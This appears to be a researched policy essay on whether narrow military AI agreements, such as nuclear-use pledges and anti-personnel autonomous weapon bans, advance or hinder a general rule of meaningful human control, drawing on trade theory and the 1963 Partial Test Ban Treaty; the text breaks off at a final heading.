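# Narrow military AI agreements and the path to a general rule of human control

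## The narrow rules, the general standard and the gap between them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to watch for attacks, draw up lists of targets and, in a growing number of weapons, choose what to strike. Governments have discussed for more than a decade which of these tasks a person must keep. On Friday 20 November 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Early the next day, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) ended a week of talks in Geneva without committing themselves to binding rules on autonomous weapons, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). It is unclear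 whether limited promises bring a general law closer or make it easier to do without one.

A narrow agreement is a rule or pledge on military AI that applies to one use or one class of target. Examples include a pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear use and a proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. No treaty contains a general human control standard, which would require meaningful human control over every use of lethal force, whatever the weapon or target.

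### Weapons, software and control

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It typically carries a target profile, which describes what its sensors should detect, such as a shape or a heat pattern, and it strikes when something matches. The person who launched it may not know exactly what it will hit or when.

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) spent 2024 to 2026 on a draft that diplomats call the rolling text. The December 2025 version, *Rolling text* (2025), defines such a weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" with no human operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person set the target's parameters beforehand. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair added that last point because some feared that the word "identify"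 would narrow the definition. The fear is reasonable, since a landmine crudely selects its victim but can hardly be said to identify anyone. In *Comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), the British advocacy group Article 36 had counted mines among the weapons that an earlier draft covered.

A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions to a person who formally decides. The software may do nearly all the work of finding the target, but it falls outside the CCW definition because a person acts between the recommendation and the strike. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the artificial intelligence–nuclear nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes similar uses of AI in nuclear forces, both existing and potential. These uses are in early warning, targeting and decision support within nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which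 leaders receive warning and order nuclear use.

Meaningful human control has no agreed definition. Roughly, it means that a person understands what the weapon will do, can foresee and limit its effects, and can stop it. The rolling text uses a similar phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and lists accompanying measures. Among other things, states should have a human assess the legal obligations and should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They should also ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission, and that someone can switch it off in time or that it disables itself. Human Rights Watch considers the choice between the two phrases less important than what they describe (*Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2026).

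States disagree about what human control requires. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that human control is important but that each state should decide on its forms and methods, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Türkiye said for the record that the word "control" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control of a weapon, according to another United Nations transcript. Two governments could therefore endorse human control in good faith while one means that an officer approves each strike and the other means that an officer marked an area on a map an hour earlier.

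Agreements can also differ in legal force. A political commitment is a public promise that a government can drop without breaking the law, while a binding treaty creates obligations under international law for the states that join it. The CCW's experts have considered both a legally binding instrument and a political declaration, according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*. The Shenzhen understanding between Trump and Xi is at most a political commitment, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how it would work.

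An agreement's legal force does not depend on its breadth. A treaty can strictly bind its parties on a very narrow subject, while a declaration that covers all of warfare can be legally non-binding.

### What each rule would cover

Negotiators can limit a use, a class of target or a whole technology. A limit on a use bars machines from a particular job, such as ordering a nuclear launch, but leaves the same software unrestricted in every other job. A limit on a class of target restricts what commanders may attack with an autonomous weapon, so the same drone can be illegal to use against infantry but legal to use against a radar station. Militaries can still keep the drone, and switching its targets from radars to people may take little more than new software. A ban on all autonomous weapons would limit a technology, and would apply to the drone whatever its target.

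Unlike these, a general human control standard applies to the use of force, so it does not have to ban any machine, and it also covers software that is not a weapon.

| Case | Nuclear-use rule | Anti-personnel rule | General human control standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch order | Yes: a person must decide | No | Yes |
| Drone that picks out a soldier | No | Yes: banned outright | Yes: lawful only under meaningful human control |
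| Drone that picks out a crewed tank | No | No | Yes: lawful only under meaningful human control |
| Target list drawn up by software and approved by an officer | No | No | Yes: the officer's control must be meaningful |

A nuclear-use rule would forbid a nuclear-armed state from letting software order a launch as soon as its sensors reported an attack. A harder case is a president who orders a launch because of a warning that software produced. In 1983 a malfunction in the Soviet Union's partly automated early-warning system, Oko, falsely indicated an American missile attack. A leader who had fired on that warning would have complied with the wording of a rule that a human must decide. Su and colleagues found broad agreement on human control in nuclear decision making, but states have yet to define which actions it covers.

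A drone might search a stretch of ground, find a figure that matches its profile of an enemy soldier, and attack. The *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, proposes a ban on autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and on those whose target profile otherwise represents a person. Under that ban, the drone would be illegal however careful its commander was. Under a general standard, its legality would depend on human control. A commander who confined the drone to a small area for ten minutes and could call it back might satisfy a loose reading of the standard, but not one that requires a person to approve each strike.

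The anti-personnel rule therefore covers far fewer cases than the general standard, but it can be stricter in the soldier's case. Human Rights Watch accordingly asks for two prohibitions, one on systems that target people and one on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. The ICRC's *International humanitarian law and policy* page sets out a similar structure, with bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, and strict limits on all others.

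If the same drone carries the profile of a tank, the ban does not seem to apply as the ICRC words it, because the profile represents a vehicle, even though the people inside may well die. The ICRC lists tanks among "military objectives by nature", the only category of target it would allow for autonomous weapons. It does so because a tank is much less likely to have become a civilian object by the time of the strike than, for example, a bus that carried troops for a while and then returned to its route. This is a sensible way to protect civilians, but it does not protect the crew. A general standard would treat the tank and the soldier alike.

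The last case involves no autonomous weapon. Software ranks two hundred possible targets, and an officer goes down the list approving them. Neither narrow rule applies, but a general standard would, at least in Article 36's version, which covers any "practice in the use of force" that lacks meaningful human control. Applying it would mean asking how long the officer had for each entry, whether they could see the evidence, and whether they could realistically refuse. Under the rolling text, states should reduce automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output over one's own judgement, but only for autonomous weapons.

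A CCW treaty on autonomous weapons could cover weapons that attack soldiers and tanks. It would probably not cover nuclear launch orders, because the convention deals with conventional arms, and it would not cover AI-generated target lists, because a person approves them. Even the treaty that diplomats could not agree to negotiate in November would therefore have fallen well short of a general standard of human control.

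### Where states negotiate

Bilateral summits are the quickest route because only two leaders have to agree. These summits usually produce political commitments, such as Trump and Xi's agreement in September 2026 to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

The UN General Assembly includes every member state and can act by majority vote. Its resolutions do not bind states, though it can start treaty negotiations. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025) notes that resolutions in 2023 and 2024 echoed an earlier CCW statement that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons.

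The CCW is a framework treaty with 128 parties. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) counts five protocols under the treaty, each on a specific kind of weapon. The CCW can produce binding law, but it decides by consensus, so any one party can block a decision.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) cover military AI as a whole and issue non-binding documents. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed and other states could use the summits to compare views and align principles.

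The limits of the forums match the gap in the rules fairly closely. The General Assembly and REAIM can discuss all four cases, but neither can bind states by its own decisions. The CCW can write law for some of the cases, if no state objects.

### Stepping stone or ceiling

A narrow agreement is a stepping stone if it makes a broader one more likely or brings it sooner, and a ceiling if it makes a broader one less likely or delays it. Both definitions compare what happened with what would have happened without the narrow agreement, and nobody can observe the latter.

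For this reason the order of events proves little about whether a narrow ban led to a general standard. Suppose that states ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons in 2028 and adopt a general standard in 2040. The ban may have helped by teaching them how to define and inspect such weapons. But a massacre in 2039 may have prompted the standard instead, or the same change of governments may have produced both agreements. The standard may even have been within reach by 2032 and been delayed because the ban made the talks less urgent. In that case the ban was a ceiling, even though a broad rule came after it.

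Assuming that a narrow rule blocked progress whenever no broader rule follows is the opposite mistake, and it is just as easy to make. States tend to settle for a narrow rule where a broad one has already met resistance. The narrow rule may have blocked progress, or a broad rule may have been hard to agree on from the start.

Since that comparison can't be made, the next best option is to look for evidence of the mechanisms involved. A narrow rule could become a ceiling through pressure relief, the loss of public or diplomatic demand for a broad rule once the narrow one removes the most visible harm. It could also do so through displacement, in which military activity shifts from what the rule forbids to what it still allows. In contrast, a continuation clause, treaty text that commits the parties to keep negotiating toward a wider rule, might keep that rule on the agenda. Stronger evidence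 of this effect would be a government changing its position and citing the narrow agreement as its reason, or talks on a similar weapon having stalled where no narrow agreement existed.

The wording of an agreement will not settle the matter alone. In September 2026 the CCW's experts adopted their set of draft elements by consensus, which both Austria and Türkiye joined. Austria wanted the elements to be the basis for negotiating a protocol, while Türkiye said the group's work should not be a step towards a legal instrument.

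Dates can at least rule out some explanations. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) tracks the number of states willing to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, which rose from 46 at the end of 2025 to 76 on 4 September 2026. That rise came before the Shenzhen understanding, though someone will probably credit the understanding if a treaty emerges in 2028. The understanding is also hard to blame for the deadlock in Geneva, because Russia was not a party to it and had already told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions.

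## When accepting a partial agreement is better than holding out

A government that wants a general rule of human control will sometimes be offered a narrower agreement. It can accept and keep pressing for the rest, or refuse, hoping that pressure for the general rule will last. The better choice depends on how much harm the narrower agreement would prevent and how it would affect the chances of a general one.

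### The case for accepting

A narrow rule can reduce harm now. If states banned autonomous weapons that target people in 2028, then argued for fifteen years about tanks and targeting software, people on the battlefield would be protected from the banned weapons in the meantime. The broad rule may also be out of reach. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) consider a ban on all military AI probably infeasible but think that arms control may work in specific cases. According to CNAS (2024), the Washington think tank where Scharre works, he later wrote that governments could adopt many practical regulations on autonomous weapons even if a full ban was unrealistic, and that the time to do so was running out. In Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute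 (SIPRI) wants negotiators to drop the "ban or bust" mentality because such weapons already cause casualties every day in Ukraine.

A small agreement might also build trust between rivals. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called this "a good place to start" and a sign that the two countries could manage risk while competing, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). But Sullivan also said that neither country had been about to give AI that control. If so, keeping this agreement would be only weak evidence that they would keep a harder one.

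A partial agreement can also set a precedent. Once a government has accepted that a person must decide in one area, it has to explain why the principle stops there, but an explanation is easy to find. *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear Is Just the Tip* (Center for AI Policy, 2024) welcomed the statement as a step towards AI safety, but argued that limits on other autonomous weapons would be far harder to agree. Automation can give an army a decisive advantage, and most armies will want the faster response. If that is right, the nuclear precedent may neither harm nor help a general standard.

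Procedures seem more likely to carry over to a wider rule. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* recommends testing crisis hotlines regularly, setting up new ones that also cover AI incidents, and revisiting the rules for notifying other states of exercises with autonomous systems. States can do much of this without a comprehensive treaty. Officials who had learned to report and discuss one kind of incident would already have experience to build on when a wider rule was adopted.

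Some authors prefer a narrow rule because the broad talks have produced so little. An article in Lawfare notes that years of discussion at the CCW had yielded eleven guiding principles but no treaty. It contrasts this with a separate negotiation in which nuclear-armed states would ban research and development of autonomous and semi-autonomous AI-enabled nuclear weapons. Such a ban would be narrow in subject but quite demanding, because it would forbid building the systems as well as using them.

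### The case for holding out

One worry is that a partial agreement will relieve the pressure for a general rule, because campaigns depend on public attention. A machine that hunts people makes headlines more easily than software that ranks targets for an officer. If a treaty bans the machine, journalists and ministers may lose interest, and campaigners who still want rules on the software will have lost their best argument for being heard.

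Companies shifting to weapons that are still legal would add to the problem. A company that can no longer sell drones that target people could move its engineers to drones that target vehicles, including crewed ones. By the time anyone proposed banning those, the company would have orders to protect and commanders would have built their plans around the drones.

Governments could also claim that a partial agreement had dealt with the problem. In February 2023 the United States published a non-binding declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which 45 other countries had joined by November. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023) describes the American approach as an attempt to "fend off calls" for a binding ban on killer robots. This is a reporter's reading of the motive, but it fits the computer scientist Stuart Russell's account of earlier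 American conduct. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, he wrote that the United States had joined Russia in preventing any discussion of a binding instrument and had called in 2021 for a non-binding code of conduct instead. The declaration was not a narrow agreement, since it covered military AI in general, but a government can use a narrow agreement or a non-binding one as a substitute for a binding general rule.

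A narrow definition can also make a ban nearly meaningless. According to Breaking Defense, China has tended to count a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and nobody can shut it off. China can therefore support a ban that covers almost nothing an army would want to build. Every party to a treaty with that definition could still announce that it had banned autonomous weapons.

Several authors and campaigners hold views close to the ceiling argument. Catherine Connolly of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots told Breaking Defense that guidelines and political declarations were not "enough". The anti-nuclear campaigner Melissa Parke (2023) considers even a treaty banning autonomous weapons only a "necessary first step", and says the larger aim is to eliminate nuclear weapons. SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) observes that the governance of AI in nuclear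 weapons has stayed centred on keeping a human in the loop while the technology has moved quickly. *Stepping back from the brink* (2021) argues for the general standard itself, calling a binding duty to keep meaningful human control difficult, but imperative and feasible.

None of these positions amounts to the ceiling claim. Connolly objects that voluntary rules do too little, but someone can believe that and still think them a useful start. The ceiling claim also requires that people who would have kept pushing for a broad rule will stop once they have a narrow one. That is plausible, but it needs its own evidence.

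### Why negotiators split a package

Cold War diplomats faced the same choice. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it and took an all-or-nothing position on disarmament. According to *Bargaining for test ban treaties*, that position changed in 1955, when Moscow "unbundled" a nuclear test ban from its package for general and complete disarmament. The talks that followed aimed to ban all tests but ended in the partial ban of 1963.

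In bargaining theory, two sides can make a deal if it creates a surplus, which is a gain they can divide that they wouldn't have without the deal. For the test ban, the surplus was a slower arms race. An example with invented numbers shows why it might help to negotiate such an item separately. Suppose a test ban is worth 3 to each power, while troop cuts are worth 4 to the first and leave the second worse off by 5. As a package, the first power gains 7 and the second loses 2, so the second refuses. If they negotiate the test ban alone, both gain 3 and both sign. If they held out for the package, each would go without that gain for as long as they disagreed about troops.

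Negotiating items separately can prevent a deal. Suppose one state leads in autonomous drones and another in targeting software. A limit on drones would leave the first state worse off by 1 unit and the second better off by 4, and a limit on software would do the reverse. Neither limit can pass alone, because one state would lose, but together they leave each state better off by 3. If a third party pressured the drone leader into accepting the drone limit first, the software leader would already have what it wanted and would have little reason to accept the software limit. This is probably the best theoretical reason to refuse a narrow rule, but it applies only where the items are worth trading for each other.

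A narrow commitment isn't always easier to agree on than a broad one. The first version of the 2023 American declaration included a commitment to human control over nuclear use. US officials then removed it so that it would not become "a stumbling block for States to endorse" the broader text, as the State Department's Bonnie Jenkins explained in Breaking Defense.

People also judge partial measures differently depending on what they want from arms control. *The Purposes of Arms Control* finds that advocates of disarmament often accept limited measures if they see them as part of a longer programme. Many of them praise the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, although it covered only land-based missiles of certain ranges in two countries. Advocates of stability, who mainly want to limit weapons that reward striking first, tend to see partial measures as missed chances to control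 the whole technical problem. So people with the more ambitious goal can be more willing to accept a partial agreement. With military AI, someone who objects to machines killing people might welcome an anti-personnel ban as a beginning, while someone who fears that automated forces will escalate a crisis in minutes would get very little from it.

### Agreements that ask little of their members

States keep most of their treaties, so some scholars have concluded that treaties work well without much punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, think this conclusion is premature. They compare it to the reasoning of a school board member who finds no more mistakes at school concerts in a district that has cut rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. The orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments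 likewise choose which treaties to sign, and may choose ones that are easy to keep.

Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model of two countries with tariffs of 100 percent, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating as the agreed cuts get larger. A 5 percent cut holds if each side expects cheating to bring two periods of retaliation. With the values they chose, even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

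Downs and colleagues found many shallow agreements in the arms control record. The 1979 SALT II treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union reduced launchers and bombers, but allowed total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent by 1985, roughly what both sides had already planned. The later START agreement cut strategic warheads by about 40 percent without enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues accept that it may be a counterexample, but they point out that the baseline for those cuts was the behaviour of a Soviet system that soon ceased to exist.

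A pledge not to let AI launch nuclear weapons is fairly shallow if nobody intended to do it. An anti-personnel ban would be much deeper, because it would deny armies something they want. We could therefore infer almost nothing about compliance with the second from perfect compliance with the first. This point is weaker than the ceiling claim, though. Downs and colleagues think that cooperation may well begin with undemanding agreements, and doubt only that it can go much further without enforcement. They also concede that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

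An agreement can also start with few members instead of a narrow subject. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom show in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) why founders might admit states in sequence according to their preferences, which eases the usual trade-off between a treaty's depth and the number of states in it. They tested the idea on the European Union and twenty environmental agreements. On autonomous weapons, willing states could write a strict general rule among themselves and let others join later. This would avoid the CCW's consensus rule, but the states with the most advanced weapons might never join.

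### What the trade debate adds

Trade economists have argued about a similar question since 1991, when Jagdish Bhagwati asked whether regional trade deals were "building blocks" or "stumbling blocks" on the way to global free trade. Larry Summers was optimistic and thought reasonable regional deals were as likely to speed up general liberalisation as to slow it down. *Preferential Trade Liberalization* separates this "time-path" question from the older question of whether a deal benefits its members. The same distinction is useful for weapons agreements, because a narrow rule can be good for the people it protects without leading to a general one.

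*Big-Think Regionalism* (Baldwin, 2008) reviews several ways a regional trade deal could block a global one. In "cherry-picking", a few similar countries form a bloc that gives them most of the gains from free trade with little of the political pain. They then reject the global deal because the remaining steps would bring them mostly pain, even though they would have accepted the full deal at the start. A regional deal can also turn industries against a global one. *Regional Trade Agreements* (Freund and Ornelas, 2009) gives the example of carmakers in one country and steelmakers in another, who might have supported global free trade but oppose it once a regional deal gives them a larger market still protected from outside competition.

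When countries cut tariffs in exchange for cuts elsewhere, exporters gain a reason to lobby against protection at home. Baldwin argues that the cuts then make exporting industries larger and protected industries smaller, so the next round of cuts meets less resistance.

The evidence on whether regional trade deals help or hinder global ones is mixed. In the Uruguay Round, the global trade talks that ended in 1994, the United States cut tariffs less than a statistical model predicted on goods for which it had already given regional partners preferences. Baldwin reads this as a sign that regional deals slowed global liberalisation but did not stop it. But an analysis of Latin American countries on VoxEU, which compares how they treated outsiders in sectors with large and small preferences, concludes that regional deals there helped wider liberalisation. The North American trade agreement may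 even have revived the Uruguay Round by showing Europeans that the United States had alternatives. Freund and Ornelas judge the overall effect on global talks unresolved, since nobody can rerun those talks with fewer regional deals.

That last difficulty applies fully to arms control, and so does cherry-picking. If an anti-personnel ban removed most of the public horror but required armies to give up little, a general standard would then bring governments mostly military disadvantages. The carmakers' counterpart is the drone company that has moved from targeting people to targeting vehicles.

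The reasons for optimism about partial trade agreements apply less well to weapons. Momentum in trade talks depends on protected industries shrinking, but a narrow weapons ban might not shrink the arms industry if the same firms can make the permitted weapons. A trade bloc can also hurt the exporters it excludes, which gives their governments a reason to join, while a state outside a weapons ban keeps its weapons and may gain an advantage over the states inside. Momentum towards a general standard would have to come from something else, such as stigma, shared procedures or a change in what armies think they need.

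### A threshold for accepting

A simple model can illustrate how these considerations combine, though nobody has measured the quantities in it. Let B be the yearly value of a broad rule and N the yearly value of the narrow rule, which the broad one would absorb. Let r be the discount rate, the rate at which people count later benefits for less. Let p be the yearly chance that states agree on the broad rule if they have no narrow one, and q the yearly chance if they already have one.

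A benefit of B every year for ever is worth B/r today. Holding out is worth less than that, because the broad rule may take a long time to come:

Value of holding out = (B/r) × p/(r + p)

Accepting brings N each year until the broad rule arrives, and B each year after that:

Value of accepting = (N + qB/r)/(r + q)

Accepting is better when the second value is greater than the first. Multiplying out and cancelling leaves N(r + p) + Bq > Bp, and dividing by B gives the threshold:

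q > p − (N/B)(r + p)

The table uses B = 10 and r = 0.03. The average wait for a broad rule is one divided by its yearly chance, so a chance of 0.05 means an average wait of 20 years.

| N | p | q must be above | Average wait without the narrow rule | Longest average wait worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 20 years | 20 years |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.042 | 20 years | About 24 years |
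| 3 | 0.05 | 0.026 | 20 years | About 38 years |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 100 years | About 167 years |
| 3 | 0.01 | Any value will do | 100 years | No limit |

When p is 0.05, a narrow rule worth a tenth as much as the broad one justifies only a small delay in getting the broad rule, while one worth three tenths as much justifies nearly doubling the wait. If N is near zero because the narrow rule bans only what nobody intended to do, the rule is worth having only if it makes the broad one more likely.

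In the last row, a broad rule is so unlikely that a decent narrow rule is worth taking even if it ends all hope of the broad one, because 3 a year for ever is worth 100 today and holding out is worth only about 83. Pessimism about a broad rule is therefore a reason to accept less. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* supports that pessimism, citing President Trump's 2025 security strategy, which promises American dominance in autonomous weapons, and a January 2026 Pentagon plan to adopt AI faster. But a growing group of states is willing to negotiate on the CCW experts' text, and they could start elsewhere if the CCW stays blocked.

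It would also be hasty to set N at zero for every nuclear pledge, because N depends on the size of the harm as well as its likelihood. If a war would kill 300 million people, a pledge that lowered its yearly chance by one in 100,000 would save 3,000 lives a year on average. A pledge might do that by restraining a future government with different intentions, though a merely political commitment may not restrain anyone.

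The model leaves out changes in technology. N could shrink as armies shift to permitted weapons, and p could fall while negotiators wait, because states find it harder to give up weapons they already rely on. The model also assumes that all states want the same thing. B may be negative for a state that plans to dominate in autonomous weapons, and such a state has a reason to offer a narrow rule if it expects that rule to delay the broad one. The other side should therefore ask why it is getting the offer, although the state might also sincerely want the narrow rule.

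The largest gap is that nobody observes p or q. When N = 1 and p = 0.05, the decision depends on whether the narrow rule lowers the yearly odds by more than 0.8 percentage points, a difference far too small for any diplomat or historian to estimate. When N = 3, the margin is 2.4 points, so a rough judgement is more likely to be good enough.

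## What the 1963 Partial Test Ban stopped and what it moved underground

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain spent almost five years trying to ban all nuclear tests. In 1963 they agreed instead on the Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT), which banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and they kept testing underground.

### Five years of talks about inspections

Fear of fallout, the radioactive debris that an open-air nuclear explosion scatters over long distances, did much to bring the three governments together. In early 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific released 15 megatons, nearly twice what its designers expected. The fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and contributed to the death of one of its crew. The three governments held 231 atmospheric tests from 1953 to 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*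 (Burr and Montford, 2003).

In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop. That summer scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a ban. They concluded that about 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. President Eisenhower then offered to suspend testing for a year, and talks opened on 31 October 1958. After more tests that autumn, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did not test again until September 1961.

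Underground tests were the main difficulty in negotiating the ban. An explosion in the open air leaves debris that other countries can collect, but an underground one registers on a seismograph much like a small earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted the right to send a team to the site of any suspicious tremor, as the US negotiator Alexander Akalovsky explained to ADST, an archive of diplomats' recollections. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev expected such teams to spy. He had some reason to, because Eisenhower valued inspections partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into Soviet society.

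In January 1959 the Americans announced that new data from their underground tests suggested such tests would be much harder to tell from earthquakes, because far more earthquakes seemed to resemble explosions than scientists had assumed. Soviet diplomats called this a diversion. The American estimate of the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union was much too high, but the work behind it was so secret that nobody found the error for several years. American physicists also calculated that a country could cheat by muffling an explosion in a huge cavern, although hiding a ten-kiloton explosion would require a cavern of about a million cubic metres.

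From 1960 the dispute centred on how many inspections a year each side would accept. Burr and Montford are the source for most of the offers below, and the figure of seven comes from an official history of the US arms control agency held by the LBJ Library (2025).

| Date | American and British position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | About 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 | Inspections still required | None |
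| January 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | None, if underground tests stayed legal | None |

President Kennedy had privately authorised his negotiator to settle for five on-site inspections a year. But in March 1963 Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he "would add not a single one" to his own offer.

### Ten days in Moscow

The Western powers had offered several times to leave underground tests out of a ban. In April 1959 Eisenhower proposed a ban on atmospheric tests up to an altitude of 50 kilometres, with talks to widen it later. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered an atmospheric ban in September 1961, days after the Soviet Union had resumed testing. In August 1962 the United States and Britain presented two draft treaties, a full ban with inspections and a partial ban without them. James Goodby, who drafted much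 of the partial one, told the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training that the message to the Soviets was to take one or the other. Moscow rejected the full ban because it required inspections and the partial ban because it let testing continue, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*.

For four years the Soviet government held out, at least publicly, for a ban on all nuclear tests. In November 1961 it countered with a partial ban and an indefinite moratorium on underground tests, with no inspections. The Americans and British refused. They had just seen the Soviets end an informal moratorium with a day's notice.

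Testing grew while the two sides argued. The superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, including a Soviet bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever exploded. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both governments more eager to reduce tension. On 10 June 1963 Kennedy announced new talks and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not.

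Khrushchev reversed his position on 2 July. In a speech in East Berlin, he accused the West of wanting to use inspections for spying and called for a ban that left out underground tests. The CIA thought he wanted to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, isolate China and ease tensions in Europe enough to cut defence spending. The partial ban also allowed him to avoid inspections.

Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July. Kennedy's envoy, Averell Harriman, raised a full ban first, but Khrushchev would not accept even one inspection. The American record of their talks, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, describes a partial ban "as a first step towards the comprehensive agreement". The negotiators initialled the text on 25 July and ministers signed it on 5 August. A party may test underground only if no radioactive debris ends up outside its borders, according to Atomic Archive's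 *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*.

### What the Joint Chiefs asked for

Kennedy still needed Senate approval, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, could probably have defeated the treaty by testifying against it. In a July 1963 recording transcribed by the Acronym Institute, he worried that news of their formal opposition to even an atmospheric ban would leak while Harriman was in Moscow.

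The Chiefs set out their position in the *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12*, published by the Office of the Historian. They thought that the Soviet Union led in very large weapons and that the treaty would stop the United States from catching up, while the Soviets could probably catch up in small weapons by testing underground. The Chiefs would accept these disadvantages in return for four safeguards: a programme of "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests, modern laboratories that would attract and keep weapons scientists, facilities ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and better means of detecting violations.

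The administration agreed, the Chiefs supported the treaty, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. Kennedy's aide Carl Kaysen later said the Chiefs had charged a "high price". Keeping the atmospheric test facilities ready cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion before Congress ended the programme in 1993.

This bargain may have made a full ban harder to reach. A later president who agreed to one would have had to stop the tests that Kennedy had promised to continue, and the laboratories would have had more staff and projects to defend. A narrow rule can make a broader one harder to reach even if the public never loses interest, because the people who could block the narrow rule demand commitments that conflict with the broader one.

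It is less clear that the safeguards caused much additional testing. In April 1963 the Chiefs had called for an energetic test programme "in all environments", so without a treaty they would have pressed for underground tests as well as atmospheric ones. The safeguards turned the Chiefs' existing preference into a presidential commitment.

### Where the tests went

*The Test Ban Treaty* (Delcoigne, 1973) introduced a set of articles by officials and researchers for the treaty's tenth anniversary. In one of them, Frank Barnaby, the director of SIPRI, gave counts of known and presumed explosions that clearly show the shift underground.

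| Period and place | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1945 to 4 August 1963, atmosphere | 193 | 161 | 21 | 4 | 0 | 379 |
| July 1945 to 4 August 1963, underground or under water | 111 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 120 |
| 5 August 1963 to July 1973, atmosphere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 29 | 14 | 43 |
| 5 August 1963 to July 1973, underground or under water | 261 | 121 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 394 |

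The three parties stopped atmospheric testing completely. The move underground is clearest in the Soviet case, where tests underground or under water rose from 3 in the eighteen years before the treaty to 121 in the ten years after it. The United States had started to move earlier and had already conducted 111 such tests. Within a week of the signing, it began a new series in Nevada.

Barnaby noted that underground testing had become practical by 1963, which made giving up atmospheric tests a much smaller sacrifice for the superpowers. The move underground was therefore partly a cause of the treaty as well as a result of it. In 1962 the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told Kennedy that one advantage of such a treaty was that the United States could keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating.

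The treaty's effect on the total number of tests is harder to determine. Boyer (1984), in *From Activism to Apathy*, notes that the United States held more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. That comparison is a bit unfair because the earlier period includes nearly three years without any American tests. By Barnaby's figures, the two superpowers together averaged about 26 tests a year before the treaty and about 39 a year in the decade after it, but the first average includes the 1940s, when they had few weapons to test. In 1962, the last full year before the treaty, the nuclear powers held at least 133 tests by Barnaby's count, and 178 according to Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*.

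Most nuclear tests took place after the partial ban. The United Nations' *Developments Since the Fourth Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (1994) counts some 2,000 tests since 1945, 579 of them before the treaty. Barnaby's pre-treaty count was lower, at 499, probably because governments later disclosed tests that outsiders had missed. He concluded that the treaty had not visibly slowed the arms race, except by restricting the development of very large bombs, whose military value he doubted.

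### What the treaty achieved

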